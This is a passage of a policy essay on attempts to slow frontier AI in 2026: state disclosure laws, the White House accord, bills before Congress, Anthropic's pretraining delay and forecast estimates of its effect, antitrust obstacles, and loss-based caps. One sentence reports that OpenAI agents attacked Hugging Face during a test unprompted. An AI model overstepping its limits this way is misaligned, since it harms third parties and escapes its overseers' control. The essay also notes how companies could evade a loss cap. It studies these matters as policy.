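American officials used export controls to stay ahead of China, not to slow AI as a whole, and American companies kept developing it. But the controls show that a government can restrict the supply of something frontier training needs, even when a rich and determined country wants it.

### State laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

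New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue.

Illinois has gone a little further with SB 315, which also starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

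None of the three laws limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one. They may steer companies slightly, because a developer will find it awkward to ignore a safety framework it has published, and California can punish a developer that does. But each company writes its own framework, whereas a biologist in 1976 had to follow containment rules written by the NIH.

Disclosure could still make stricter rules possible later. Regulators need to know what companies are building and what has gone wrong before they can set a sensible limit, and incident reports would provide some of that information.

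### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The main commitments are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

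The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

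Like the state laws, the accord leaves companies free to train whatever they like. The White House is considering giving the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But it cannot withdraw funding, as the NIH could, because the companies raise their own money, although some of them want government contracts.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three stricter proposals, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

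Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of these three proposals, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. If enacted, it would be the first American law aimed directly at the speed of AI progress.

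The AI industry does not oppose all such restraints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block companies from releasing dangerous models, and from training them or using them internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

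A power to block AI models works only as well as the tests used to decide which ones to block. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. American virologists have had the same trouble with the definition of dangerous research.

### Anthropic's delay

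In his first essay on pacing, published in September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than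 a few months apart.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the other steps in the essay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens earlier. Before the essay appeared, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

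Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and are better placed to check.

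### Six weeks or three days?

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model of AI progress, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

One training run will start six weeks late, but this will delay dangerous AI by only two to three days because Anthropic is still doing research. Its staff can test new methods on small models, and the existing Claude models can help them.

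A six-week delay in releasing a model can set research back by less than six weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does. If it arrives 42 days late, researchers use the older model for those days and do work that would have taken 42/1.06 days, or about 39.6, with the newer one, so they lose about 2.4 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, they would lose 21 days. The delay also gives them time to find better methods, so the run that starts in January may produce a better model than the November run would have.

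Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". By the AI Futures Project's figures, this research would offset about 94 percent of the delay. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Amodei was probably thinking of when the next model will be ready rather than when AI will become dangerous.

The same group and its model have produced estimates for other measures.

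| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

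The estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model. The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

A 14-day wait slows development more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that developers keep waiting throughout the period when AI is automating research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The cap slows development most because it reduces the research itself. A company under the cap could still use its other chips to serve customers or study safety.

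All these numbers depend on one forecasting model, made by people who want a much longer slowdown, so the numbers are not independent evidence. Lifland also warns that the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain. But the reasoning behind them is sound, because delaying one step in a process barely delays the result if the other steps continue.

The delay could still be useful. Anthropic said it wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks of work by more than 100 extra people could help with both, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. The delay looks much less useful for gaining the "extra year or two" that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that even his proposed 60-day wait would not provide that much time.

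Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he harshly criticised the 14-day wait, writing that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

### From promises to discretion

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people later signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision.

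In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November it delayed a training run. The delay shows that a leading company can hold back while its competitors continue, which is the wrong move in the simple race game. But Anthropic decides how long the delay lasts. A promise with published conditions would have let outsiders know in advance when the company had to stop, and check afterward whether it had kept its word.

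Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks companies should not make such decisions for themselves, and points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, since a later chief executive or shareholders might want to go faster.

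Competitors could slow AI development together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk soon responded favourably. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

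Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they make, because customers then get less or pay more. A company may still delay its own product, so Anthropic could delay its training run alone. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of that. But even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers nervous about the next meeting. The biologists who asked their competitors to wait in 1974 did not have this problem, because they were not selling anything.

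Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who were asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

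Some researchers are looking for limits that each company could adopt separately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until researchers were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's chief scientist replied by publishing his company's loss curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For example, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

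Companies could also evade a limit on how well their models predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit and still be dangerous. They nevertheless think such limits would do some good alongside other rules.

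### Little slowing, few limits

A sceptic can point out that after more than three years of letters, laws and accords, nobody has visibly slowed frontier AI development. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The people who run the companies say they want to go more slowly, but the technology is speeding up anyway, so it is reasonable to doubt that anyone is in control.

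A critic of the uncontrollability argument can answer that hardly anyone has tried to control AI research. No American law has forbidden a training run because the resulting model would be too capable. Companies ignored the 2023 letter because it was only a request, so their response is little evidence of how they would treat an enforced law. The chip controls, which have legal force, have had a visible effect.

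The critic has the stronger argument about what is possible. But the sceptic can reply that the lack of limits is evidence that AI research cannot be controlled, because the same money and rivalry that drive the companies also influence governments. Newsom's veto and the White House's choice of a voluntary accord both fit this view. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) offers another explanation for the lack of limits, which is that nobody has worked out what pacing would involve. Leicht expects governments to try it anyway, and thinks they may adopt a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one.

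The sceptic's best argument is that Congress could pass the first binding limit on the speed of AI progress too late. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development a great deal.
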